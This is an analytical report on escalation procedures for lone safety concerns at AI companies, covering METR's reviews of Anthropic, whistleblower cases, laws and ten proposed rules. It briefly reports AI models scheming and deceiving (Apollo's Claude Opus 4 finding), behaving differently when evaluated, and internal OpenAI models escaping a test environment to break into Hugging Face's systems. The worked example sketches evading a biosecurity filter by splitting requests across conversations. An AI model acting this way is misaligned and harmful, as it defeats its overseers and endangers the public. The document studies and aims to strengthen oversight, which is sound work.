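METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed about the threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after that date. If the rate of progress really had doubled, Anthropic could by then have made more than seven months' worth of progress at the old rate.

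METR's staff did not all agree either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Ajeya Cotra of METR was more definite and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

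Some of the apparent disagreement about speed comes from asking different questions. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is compatible with METR's factor of two, because a researcher can set up experiments 12 times faster and still wait just as long for a training run to finish. Anthropic had already clarified in April that its threshold referred to progress in capabilities, because readers could take the earlier wording to mean researchers' productivity.

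Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's dissent may have contributed to the decision, though the timing alone can't show that.

### Companies' reasons for secrecy

Readers cannot check most of METR's case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says more broadly that Anthropic does not publish everything because some information could help malicious people and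 some is commercially sensitive.

These reasons are plausible. Publishing instructions for speeding up AI research would worsen the acceleration that worried METR. But Anthropic also profits by keeping them from competitors, and an outsider can't tell whether safety or profit explains any particular deletion. The secrecy also prevents anyone without similar access from corroborating METR's judgement, which METR said readers had to rely on "much more than would be ideal". As a remedy, a second evaluator could examine the same evidence under the same confidentiality rules and publish only whether it agreed. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

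Anthropic's terms for evaluators have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any passage, though it redacted nothing. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in October, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk staff. Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish. It can redact only material in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data and details of how its models are built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

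Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, which could also help a lone dissenter inside the company. An employee whose manager has dismissed a worrying result now has someone else to show it to, though METR can decide that other things are more important to look at.

### Employees and evaluators who raised an alarm

In December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found that the company's image generator, which ran on an OpenAI model, produced violent and sexualised pictures in response to harmless requests. Anyone could have checked this by typing a few words. By his account, Microsoft acknowledged his reports but kept the product available and referred him to OpenAI, which did not reply. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and the US Federal Trade Commission. Microsoft blocked some of the requests he had complained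 about only after the broadcaster CNBC reported the story.

Google received a much weaker warning in 2022, when its engineer Blake Lemoine told managers that an experimental chatbot called LaMDA was sentient. His main evidence was the chatbot's descriptions of its own feelings, which a system trained on human writing could produce whether or not it felt anything. Ethicists and engineers at Google reviewed the claim and told him the evidence did not support it. They could only judge his evidence, because no test can settle whether a machine is sentient, but the review did not delay anything. Google later dismissed him for breaching confidentiality and called his claim "wholly unfounded".

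Cases in which one employee's concern stopped a release are harder to find. A company that heeds such a warning has little reason to announce it, so there is almost no public evidence of how often this happens. In the closest case, an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, even for use inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version after further training, which it reported had reduced the problem. Anthropic was still training the model when Apollo gave its advice, so outsiders cannot tell whether the advice delayed the launch.

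The best-known recent warning came from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Nolan (2026) reports his accusation that AI companies are racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that his announcement had over 115 million views. Coxon left after four months and needed six to keep any of his Anthropic shares, although he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence of his sincerity but has no bearing on whether he is right.

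Coxon was not alone in his warning, which echoed concerns people had raised inside and outside the industry (Huamani, 2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) makes the same point and discusses why this version spread when so many others had not. Coxon said that colleagues had described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity", according to *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026).

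Unlike Jones, Coxon was mainly making a forecast about future systems, so no engineer could settle it by repeating a test. But one of his claims is easy to check. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. An anonymous survey of all staff at each company would show how many of them believe this.

### Channels inside the companies

Going straight to the board can be risky for an employee. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, sent some of its directors a memo arguing that the company was badly protected against foreign spies. He says the company gave him a formal warning for it. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputes, and said his security concerns were not the reason. A formal channel is meant to give employees an option besides keeping quiet or bypassing their managers.

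Anthropic staff can report suspected breaches of the company's safety policy, currently the 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, examined an earlier version of the reporting rules. Under those rules, people could report anonymously through an outside service, and the channel seemed to be open to research partners and evaluators as well as employees. AIWI stressed that the rules were not a complete whistleblowing policy, because they covered only breaches of the safety policy. A revision in February 2026 added more ways to report and let employees make informal inquiries first.

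That leaves a gap for the tenth expert, who would have no breach to report if the company followed its policy and judged her trial unimportant.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must both approve if the company goes ahead partly because a model would add little to existing risks. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, though it had not yet done so when Mowshowitz discussed the August edition in *Anthropic Risk Report*. These powers are a real check on managers, but an employee's objection does not automatically trigger either one.

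Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on dangerous capabilities and makes recommendations. The company's leaders then decide, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Any employee can raise a concern about a breach of the framework or about how the company is applying it. A dissenter can therefore argue that managers have applied the rules badly without having to show that they broke them. OpenAI commits to investigating potential breaches. Under its own 2025 framework, Google DeepMind sends the results of its risk tests to internal councils.

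### Whistleblower laws and incident reports

Laws now support some of these channels. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the AI models that take the most computing power to train. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, a 2019 whistleblower directive applies to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

| Channel | Can one person start it? | Deadline | Is the person owed an answer? |
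|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer's internal channel (SB 53) | Yes, if she is a covered employee | Monthly updates, but no date for a decision | Yes |
| Report to California's attorney general | Yes, but he need not investigate | None | No |
| Incident report in California | The developer must file, and members of the public may | 15 days for developers, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
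| Incident report in New York | The developer must file | 72 hours | No |
| EU whistleblower channels | Yes, for a suspected breach of the law | Acknowledgement in seven days, feedback usually in three months | Yes |
| EU qualified alert | No, it comes from a panel | None in the AI Act | No |

SB 53 requires large developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, to let covered employees report dangers anonymously. The company must tell the employee every month how its investigation is going and what it has done. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A single concern therefore reaches the board, but this could take three months, and the model may already have been on sale for weeks by then.

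An employee has protection if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. She does not need a second person to agree with her, and she does not have to prove that anyone broke a law. However, the protection applies only to a "covered employee", someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes a salesperson who comes across an alarming result, and it excludes the tenth expert if the company has hired her only as an outside adviser.

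The EU directive protects a wider range of people, including contractors, former employees and job applicants. They can go directly to a public authority, which must normally give them feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. They can also go public if nobody acts in time, or at once if they have reasonable grounds to think the danger to the public is imminent. But they must be reporting a suspected breach of EU law, so the tenth expert would need to argue that the company had broken one of its duties under the AI Act, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. New York's general labour law already protects workers who disclose a substantial and specific danger to the public, and it does not require a breach.

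Incident reports have shorter deadlines, but they cover harm and loss of control more than warnings. Under SB 53, deception by a model can be a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt, but only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out, with good reason, because developers would otherwise have to report their own safety tests whenever they worked, and might run fewer of them. The company therefore probably would not have to report the tenth expert's trial, although the same behaviour in ordinary use could count as an incident.

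### The EU's qualified alert

The AI Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest models. The panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or is powerful enough to fall under the Act's strictest rules. The alert must name a contact at the developer and give the facts and the panel's reasons.

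After an alert, the Commission can demand documents, test the model and, if it finds a serious risk, require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The Act makes all of these steps optional and sets no deadline for deciding whether to take them.

The panel issues the alert as a body, so one worried member must first persuade her colleagues. The Act left the procedure to a separate regulation, which allows the panel up to 60 members. If a simple majority of a full panel had to agree, a member who had seen something alarming would need the support of 30 others. Many of them would specialise in other subjects, and few would have seen her evidence. Members must also keep the information they receive confidential, so a member who fails to persuade the panel can't simply publish the developer's data.

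That would be a high bar for a step that only lets the Commission start asking questions. One member can still write to the AI Office, as anyone can, but the letter would not have the legal standing of an alert.

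## Proposed rules for escalating a single credible concern

The ten proposed rules below are for a company deciding whether to release an AI model. Several borrow from the dissent procedure of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. No company has tried them as a set. Each rule has some evidence behind it and a weakness that could make it fail.

### Recording and judging a concern

Rule 1: Record every expert's answer and reasons before any of them sees the group's answers.

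People revise their estimates for good or bad reasons once they know what others think, and a company that keeps only the final answers cannot tell which reasons were at work. In Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, the number of alarming answers fell from five at first to none at the end, and outsiders could question that change only because the company had reported both figures. But a first answer is also the one most likely to contain a misreading or a typing error, so it should be reported with the final answer and is a poor basis for action by itself.

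Under Rule 2, reviewers should judge a concern by its mechanism, its evidence, the reporter's competence to make the observation, and the result that would prove it wrong, never by how many people share it or by one past success.

To be escalated, a lone concern should rest on evidence the other experts lack, such as a trial only one person ran. If the others have the same evidence, their disagreement counts for more. The number of supporters is a poor test, because it would have excluded more than half of the drug reports that Venning found convincing. A past success is also a poor test, as the economists' record of extreme forecasts showed.

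The NRC similarly requires dissenters to describe the agency's position, how their own view differs, what could happen if the agency does nothing, and what it could do instead. However, in its directive, the agency tells reviewers to ignore a dissenter's qualifications and possible motives. Ignoring motives and job titles seems right, but it matters whether a person who reports a broken safeguard knows how to test one.

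This rule could turn away someone who is right because they understood the same report better than everyone else, or someone who rightly suspects that a model is hiding its abilities. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. If so, a reassuring test result would not prove the second person's suspicion wrong.

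### Investigating it

Rule 3: Let one credible concern start an inquiry, but require stronger evidence before any costly or irreversible action.

In the earlier example, this arrangement caught 66% of real risks when only one of five reviewers could recognise the danger, compared with 23% when a second reviewer had to agree. Some safety engineers would give a single doubt more power in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) apply a method in which an unresolved doubt about any step leaves the overall claim unsupported. Someone must then refute the doubt, fix the problem or accept that a minor doubt remains.

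Barrett and colleagues also show how hard it is to remove doubt altogether. They examined a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, which rested on seven judgements. If the judgements are independent and each has probability $p$ of being right, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires

$$p^7 = 0.95, \qquad p \approx 0.993$$

One of the seven was that the company would take a dangerous system offline within a day, and nobody can justifiably be 99.3% sure of that. A company that let every doubt block a release would release almost nothing, so under the rule a lone concern leads only to an inquiry.

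*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) raises the same issue about automated checks, whose authority needs to be narrow enough that one wrong result cannot immediately trigger something harmful. The distinction between inquiry and action becomes less useful as the release date approaches, because an inquiry that reports after the release has in effect allowed it.

Rule 4: Make the organisation seek corroboration, by a deadline, from a test or reviewer independent of both sides.

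Loke and colleagues found that nobody had evaluated 52 of 63 published drug warnings in detail. This was probably because it was nobody's job. Outside reviewers can find problems that insiders miss. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports important gaps in Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme (pursue hidden goals), and says these gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

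Reviewers must be independent financially as well as in their opinions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts where participants warned that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. The NRC's panels normally have three members, including one from a list that the dissenter may supply. This protects the dissenter from a hostile panel, though the member chosen from her list may not be neutral either.

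A short deadline makes a thorough and independent check harder. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two reviews by outsiders inside AI companies. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The team could not query the model involved, and it had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A week is probably enough to find out whether a filter works if the reviewers have access from the first day, but it is not enough to find out whether a model can be trusted.

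Rule 5 is to set the threshold for each step in advance, according to how severe and reversible the harm would be and how burdensome the step would be.

The break-even rule shows why the bar can be far lower for an inquiry than for cancelling a release. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, reviewed the NRC's dissent processes and collected more than 400 complaints and worries about them. His interviewees largely agreed that the processes should stay open to all staff and that the effort spent on each case should match its importance.

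If several concerns compete for the same investigators, Barrett and colleagues suggest a score for deciding which to take first:

$$\text{score} = \frac{w_P P + w_I I}{w_E E}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the doubt is right, $I$ is how much refuting it would raise confidence in the safety case, and $E$ is the effort needed to find out, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The company chooses the three weights, $w$. Barrett and colleagues use the score only after dealing with doubts that threaten the logic of the case or would force major changes.

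Even then the formula can mislead, because it adds $P$ and $I$. With equal weights and equal effort, a doubt with a 90% chance of being right and no effect on the case outranks one with a 5% chance and an effect of 0.8. Multiplying $P$ by $I$ would rank them correctly. A better formula would still depend on whoever supplies the numbers, and a manager who wants the release can call the harm minor. Setting the escalation threshold before anyone has filed a concern makes that harder, but doesn't prevent it.

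Rule 6: Allow short, reversible holds on a release that expire on a fixed date.

A hold gives the inquiry time to finish. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, ten reviewers who could each permanently veto a release would block 82% of the beneficial ones. If their vetoes expired, each mistaken veto would delay a release by a few days. Holds are also useful because reviews can be slow, as METR's 113-day review of Anthropic's report showed.

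Managers who dislike an inquiry could stall until the hold expires. To discourage this, the company can require a written explanation from whoever releases a model before the inquiry has reported. A hold on public release also doesn't stop the company from using the model internally, and Pistillo and colleagues point out that companies already use their most capable systems this way.

### Deciding and answering

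Rule 7: Have someone outside the project make the decision and answer the dissenter in writing.

A written answer makes it harder to settle a dispute without the final decision-makers hearing about it. On the night before the Challenger launch, managers at Marshall treated the dispute as settled, and the officials who made the final launch decision never heard that Thiokol's engineers had objected. Harrison reports that managers at the US Food and Drug Administration's drug centre must write a memo explaining why when they decide against a recommendation. The agency's staff survey results improved after it made differing opinions more visible. For AI companies, Charnock and colleagues recommend making a senior safety employee accountable for the response and sending serious or unresolved concerns to the board.

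That employee still works for the company and may know less about the science than the people in dispute. A written answer can also be a well-argued defence of a decision already made.

Rule 8: Send the decision-maker the minority report and every expert's estimate along with the pooled figure.

In the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, the phrase "most agencies" hid that a dissenting department employed the government's main nuclear experts. A wide spread of estimates can also be a warning. Barrett and colleagues put 100 forecasting questions to panels of 50 simulated experts, all based on one small OpenAI model. The panels tended to be wrong more often when their members disagreed more, though the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053) and human panels may behave differently.

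The wording of the report also matters. Barrett and colleagues advise telling executives that a harm has a 10% chance of happening, because "a 90% chance that it won't" may encourage them to take more risk. Anyone, including a dissenter, could exploit this advice, so the report should also include the raw counts. The rule's main limitation is that it only informs the reader, like the dissenting footnotes that Carlin doubted.

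### Closing it and protecting the reporter

Rule 9: Require new evidence to reopen a closed concern, and log every outcome so that the false-alarm rate is known.

Without the first half of this rule, one determined person could keep an inquiry going for years. The NRC won't accept an issue it has already considered unless there is significant new information. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop similarly thought people should update risk models mainly when the evidence changes, rather than only on fixed dates. A substantially changed AI model ought to count as new evidence, since a safeguard that worked on the old version may fail on the new one.

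The log would let a company calculate its own rate of false alarms, as Norway's screening programme does. It should record what each inquiry found as well as the number of filings, because, as Harrison notes, that number can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. But the log will mostly contain ordinary failures, so it will provide little evidence about warnings of catastrophe. Managers can also misuse the rule by deciding that nothing is ever new.

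Rule 10: Protect anyone who reports in good faith, and limit hazardous detail to the people who need it to check the concern.

People who expect punishment will keep quiet. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of NRC employees who had filed formal objections. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

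A survey of people who had used the agency's other dissent process was much more favourable. The NRC (2014) asked the 12 who still worked there and got nine replies. All nine said that management had heard them, and eight called the review panel independent and impartial. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and excluded people who had left the agency. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, a summary by an advocacy group, only 15% of NRC staff would be willing to raise a safety concern through this process.

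Some AI companies already promise to protect employees who raise concerns. Microsoft's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), offers them anonymity and protection from retaliation. Legal protection is patchier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a possible government-led effort to build very advanced AI, suggests protecting people who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

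A concern about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information. Participants in the workshop supported sharing general findings widely but details only with trusted technical bodies. Secrecy can also hide embarrassing information, so Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to state whether a deletion affects their conclusions. Anonymity is harder to provide, because everyone on a panel of ten will know who ran the only trial.

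### A worked case

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 15 March 2027. Ten biosecurity evaluators are assessing a filter meant to stop users getting help with dangerous pathogens. On 8 March, each of them privately records the chance that, within a year, someone with basic training will use the model to get serious help towards a biological weapon. Nine answers lie between 0.5% and 2%, and the tenth is 30%.

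In half a page, the tenth evaluator reports that the filter blocked all 40 dangerous requests in the standard test, where each was made in a single conversation, but that 11 got through when she spread each one over several conversations. She thinks the filter judges each conversation separately. She would accept that she was wrong if fewer than five of 200 new requests got through the version about to go on sale. Her concern is credible, even though the other nine evaluators disagree, because she tests filters for a living and has given a mechanism, evidence that only she has, and a result that would refute her.

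The company's safety officer, who has no part in the project, opens an inquiry the same day. It will cost $150,000 and must report by the end of Wednesday 17 March. The officer gives the dissenter's finding a 10% chance of holding up, since surprising test results often come from mistakes in the test. Two outside specialists will write the 200 new requests. Neither had a role in building the filter or has ever worked with the dissenter. Only the specialists and the person grading the answers will see the details.

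On Wednesday 10 March the specialists and the evaluator agree on a one-page statement of her concern and on what each result will mean. Fewer than five successes in 200 requests will refute it, 20 or more will confirm it, and anything in between will require a larger test. If the filter let through 10% of such requests, the chance of fewer than five successes would be less than one in 100,000.

The inquiry will end three days after the planned release date, so on Friday 12 March the officer has to decide whether to order a hold. Each day's delay costs the company $2 million, or $6 million in all. The harm to set against this is what a faulty filter could do in those three days. The officer assumes a one-in-1,000 chance that somebody would use the gap to cause a $100 billion disaster, because nobody can take back instructions that a user has already copied. The expected harm is then

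$$10\% \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \$100\text{ billion} = \$10\text{ million}$$

This is more than $6 million, so the officer orders a hold until the end of 17 March. If the officer had put the chance that she was right at 5%, the expected harm would have been $5 million, and the release would have gone ahead on time while the inquiry continued. The one-in-1,000 figure is a guess, and a different guess could change the decision. This is one reason to keep the hold short.

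On 17 March the chair of the board's safety committee receives the test result, all ten estimates and the evaluator's minority report.

| | If she is right | If she is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that got through | 52 of 200 | 1 of 200 |
| What the specialists find | The filter judges each conversation separately | Her test account was running an old version of the filter |
| The chair's decision | Delay the release and repair the filter | Release the model |
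| Release date | Monday 29 March | Thursday 18 March |
| Cost of the delay | $28 million | $6 million |
| Entry in the log | Confirmed | False alarm, with its cause |

If she is right, the case for the longer delay no longer depends on one person's word. Her nine colleagues raise their estimates to between 5% and 15%. They stay below 30% because the test confirmed that the filter fails but not that anyone will exploit it. The company changes the filter to consider a user's conversations together, and on Friday 26 March a fresh set of 200 requests produces one success. Her colleagues return to about 1%. She stays at 5% because she suspects that a patient user could find another way round the filter. The final report records her estimate and her reason for it.

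If she is wrong, the chair writes to her explaining the mistake, and she lowers her estimate to 2%. The company updates the test accounts so that nobody else repeats the error. Her false alarm does not count against her at her next appraisal. If she writes again in April saying she still has a bad feeling about the filter, the concern stays closed. If she finds that six of 40 requests in another language get through, the company opens a new inquiry because that is new evidence.

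Refuting her concern only returns the company to a risk it had already accepted, and doesn't show that the filter is safe. When one request in 200 gets through, someone who tries 200 different requests has about a 63% chance of at least one success, unless the company notices and blocks the account.

False alarms are also expensive here. If one in ten such concerns proves right, the company will pay for nine unnecessary three-day delays, or $54 million, for each real flaw it finds. By the officer's figures, a three-day hold on a model with a real flaw avoids $100 million of expected harm, so the policy is worth its cost at that rate, but would not be if only one concern in 20 were right.

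### Practical objections

A company that lets one person start an inquiry may worry about having to handle hundreds. NRC staff use the agency's formal dissent processes about ten times a year at most, its top manager told Nuclear News. Ten inquiries at $150,000 each would cost $1.5 million, which a large AI company can easily afford. But the number would probably rise if people felt safer about filing, and an AI company with thousands of employees might get far more than ten.

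One way to limit the number of formal objections is to restrict which ones are accepted. Harrison found that the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts them only over serious operational or legal concerns or substantive flaws in the process. NRC managers rejected this approach and preferred to deal with minor cases more quickly. They were probably right for rare dangers, since it is often impossible to tell whether a concern is minor until someone has looked into it. A quick look can take very little effort. Under the NRC's 2023 directive, the programme manager can arrange a meeting between the dissenter and the decision-maker before any panel forms, and a concern based on a misread question can be resolved there.

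Warnings from software are harder to handle because no company could open an inquiry into every one. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of its AI agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. The rule about a single concern can apply only once a person has examined a flag and thinks it worth raising, which leaves nearly all flags to other software. Checking a random sample of the flags that software dismisses would at least show how often it is wrong.

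Rivals or activists could also use the rules to delay a release. In the worked case, a false claim would delay it by three days, and invented evidence would fail the independent test. If the evidence holds up, the motive hardly matters, because the filter is broken no matter who reported it. The greater danger is that someone files a new concern every week. A company could limit each person to one hold per release and require early results from an inquiry before ordering another hold. It should withdraw protection from people who fabricate evidence, but not from people who are merely wrong.

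Pressure can also come from people who want lower estimates. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe noted that governments had put this kind of political pressure on the UN's climate panel. An executive whose bonus depends on the launch probably has more chances to influence an inquiry than an activist does, for example by choosing the reviewers.

The strongest objection is that delay is costly in a competitive market. The careful company bears the whole loss, while the benefit of avoiding a disaster goes mostly to other people. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the pressure will grow, because as AI speeds up other work, each step that waits for a human will hold up more of it. A hold may also achieve less if a rival already sells a model with the same weakness, since an attacker could use that one. In that case, the company should lower its estimate of the harm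 a hold would prevent.

Preparation can shorten the delay. Charnock and colleagues recommend settling reviewers' access, security rules and legal terms in advance, and the NRC's two trial runs suggest that a dissent process can take days instead of months. But a competitor that never checks keeps its advantage under any voluntary rule, and removing that advantage would take a law or an agreement that binds all competitors.

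Finally, a company may run inquiries only for show. Harrison's interviewees largely agreed that the NRC would in theory keep its dissent processes even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. Employees may appreciate the hearing, but if it never changes a decision, it does not protect people living near a reactor. The *Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes a technical version of this fault, in which several monitors confirmed that intermediate steps in a backup had taken place but not that a usable backup existed. Similarly, counting interviews held and memos signed does not establish that a company's filter works.

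Agreeing beforehand on what each result will mean makes a sham inquiry harder to run, because somebody then has to report how many requests got through. Charnock and colleagues also want developers to publish which of an outside evaluator's recommendations they will adopt, and later report their progress. Neither measure shows whether the inquiries would find a real danger.

### How a trial could test the rules

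The software operator in the *Case Study* said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." The solution was to recreate particular failures on purpose and confirm that the tests caught them. A company could test its panels the same way, by planting known faults in the assessments they review.

Researchers would prepare files of test results for imaginary models and ask panels of ten whether to release each model. Some files would describe a model with a serious fault that shows up only in one member's papers. Others would describe a sound model but give one member a misleading result, such as one from a test run on an old filter. The researchers would assign each panel at random to the company's usual procedure or to the ten rules. They would then count the faults each panel acted on and the sound models it delayed, and measure the time and money it spent.

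The planted faults need testing too. *Tampered ML* (2026) inserted a realistic flaw into each of a set of published machine-learning experiment designs. Human reviewers saw the original and altered designs side by side and chose the sounder one. They were then told what the flaw was and judged whether it was fair and consequential. Without a step like this, a panel might fail the trial for overlooking something that didn't matter.

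The faults should also vary in size, because a trial that used only glaring faults would make any procedure look good. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports a blinded test in which an AI auditor looked for planted flaws in models that predict patients' outcomes. In one model, the researchers reversed the effect of age on the risk of death, which changed the predictions for 96% of patients, and the auditor found the flaw in all three attempts. In another, they reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, which changed only 18% of predictions and by about half as much, and the auditor missed the flaw all three times.

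A trial with twenty faulty files under each procedure would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 23% to 66% in the share of faults that panels acted on, which is the improvement in the example with one informed reviewer. Researchers would need about 200 files without faults under each procedure to have the same chance of detecting a drop in false alarms, if the share of sound models delayed fell from 8% to 2%. Few companies could spare enough experts for this, so several would have to pool their results.

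Panellists who know that someone may have planted a fault will read more carefully than usual, which could make both procedures look better than they are. Planting a few faults in real assessments would be more realistic but riskier, and somebody outside the panel would have to hold a sealed list and remove every planted fault before the actual decision. Neither version can reproduce the fear of contradicting a manager over a product worth billions. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen staff would measure that fear better.

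The company should also decide beforehand what result would make it abandon the rules. If panels using them caught no more planted faults than panels without them, or caught a few more but caused far more delays, the company would do better to keep its old procedure and spend the money on testing its models.
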